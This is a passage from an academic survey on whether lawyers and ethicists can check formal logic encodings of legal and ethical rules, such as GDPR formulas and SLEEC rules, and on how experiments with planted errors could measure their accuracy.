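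### Different readings of the same law

When a reviewer objects to a formula, the formula may be wrong, or the reviewer may interpret the law differently. The three coders of Australia's Copyright Act wrote rules that seldom matched until they agreed on a vocabulary. Much of the initial disagreement must therefore have come from the choice of symbols, which supports Hublet and colleagues' advice to settle the symbols early. Even with a shared vocabulary, almost half the rules had no match in the best case.

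Bartolini and colleagues' logic can represent several conflicting interpretations of the same article. They hold that there is no single correct interpretation, so a reviewer should check whether a formula correctly represents one particular interpretation. However, they told each jurist to compare the formulas with her own interpretation. A jurist might then reject a faithful formula because she disagrees with the interpretation behind it, or approve one that matches her own view but not its author's.

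It would help if whoever writes a formula also wrote down its intended interpretation, including what should happen in a few difficult cases. The lawyer could then decide whether the interpretation is acceptable, and someone could check separately whether the formula gives the intended result in each case. For Article 7(1), this would distinguish a mistake in the formula from a disagreement about the article. Presumably nobody intended to exempt every controller without a processor, so that exemption is a mistake however one reads the article.

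Lawyers and programmers can avoid some of these misunderstandings by writing the formula together. Hublet and colleagues compare their method to pair programming, in which two people write code side by side, and cite the tax and benefits language Catala as a precedent. A lawyer who sits next to the programmer can explain an exception before the programmer gets it wrong. But she isn't an independent reviewer, because after an afternoon of discussion she knows what each line is supposed to mean and may read that meaning into a line that lacks it. The people who repaired their own SLEEC rules with N-Check also knew what the rules were supposed to mean. A second lawyer who hasn't attended the meetings could better test whether the finished text is clear.

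### What lawyers have and have not demonstrated

The strongest evidence is for reviewers' ability to judge interpretations and cases. About a dozen legal professionals immediately agreed on how Governatori's invented privacy act applied to a company, and reviewers in the 2026 GDPR study recognized that an AI-written rule had interpreted an exception too broadly. In both studies, people applied legal knowledge to material in more or less ordinary language. This skill is useful for validation, and engineers generally lack it.

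Lawyers have not demonstrated that they can read formulas accurately. The two Luxembourg evaluators without a background in logic answered "no" to every question about the LegalRuleML version, which at least shows that they knew their limits. They felt confident with the hand-made tables, but nobody measured whether they were right, and confidence poorly predicted accuracy in the capture-the-flag experiment.

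Researchers also disagree about how much logic a legal reviewer needs. Libal thinks a reviewer who has a good back-translation doesn't need any. Hublet and colleagues think it "likely to be infeasible" to make formulas accessible to people with no exposure to formal reasoning, even through a friendlier notation. They would recruit lawyers with some technical experience and give them moderate training. There is little evidence for either position. The Luxembourg tables made untrained lawyers feel that they understood, as Libal would expect, but the tables also concealed an error about time, which suggests that someone with technical knowledge has to check the translation.

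An experiment with planted errors, like the one suggested for back-translations, could settle much of this, especially if it also counted how many correct formulas lawyers reject. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with lawyers or ethicists, on deontic or temporal formulas. DAPRECO is only an accidental substitute, because nobody planted the faults in its formula for Article 7(1). The comments that Bartolini and colleagues discuss include one about the roles of controller and processor but none about time. Four jurists and one formula are far too few to estimate a detection rate, particularly when the table did not show one of the faults.

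The method is also laborious. The Luxembourg project had to finish every table by hand, and the two articles in the experiments are a tiny part of a knowledge base with 966 formulas. Bartolini and colleagues hoped to automate this step and to show lawyers each formula as soon as the modeller had written it, so that an early objection could improve later formulas. That seems sensible for a condition like the nominated processor, which the modellers copied from one article to the next. Correcting it in the first formula would have taken much less work than finding it later in dozens.

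### Ethicists

The evidence on ethicists is more limited, and none of it comes from asking them to audit a finished formula. The ethicists who tested GenEth chose between actions in described situations and never saw the principles the program had learned. In the N-Check sessions, an ethicist and a philosopher helped resolve conflicts, but only in SLEEC rules they had helped write. The studies suggest that ethicists can judge cases and work with rules in restricted English, but they don't show whether an ethicist could notice a prohibition missing from somebody else's formula.

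Results for lawyers may not carry over to ethicists. The jurists in Luxembourg could compare each table with an article of the GDPR, and lawyers share methods for interpreting such a text. An ethicist who reviews the curtain rule may have only a short statement of principle, such as a commitment to residents' privacy and dignity, or no agreed text at all. She has to decide what the norm should require before she can tell whether the formula requires it. If two ethicists disagree about a distressed resident who is not dressed, an experimenter can't simply count one answer as an error.

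In an experiment with ethicists, researchers could have one group agree on verdicts for a set of cases, then give a second group those verdicts and a formula that violates some of them. The researchers could then check objectively whether the second group found the violations, even if its members would have preferred other verdicts.
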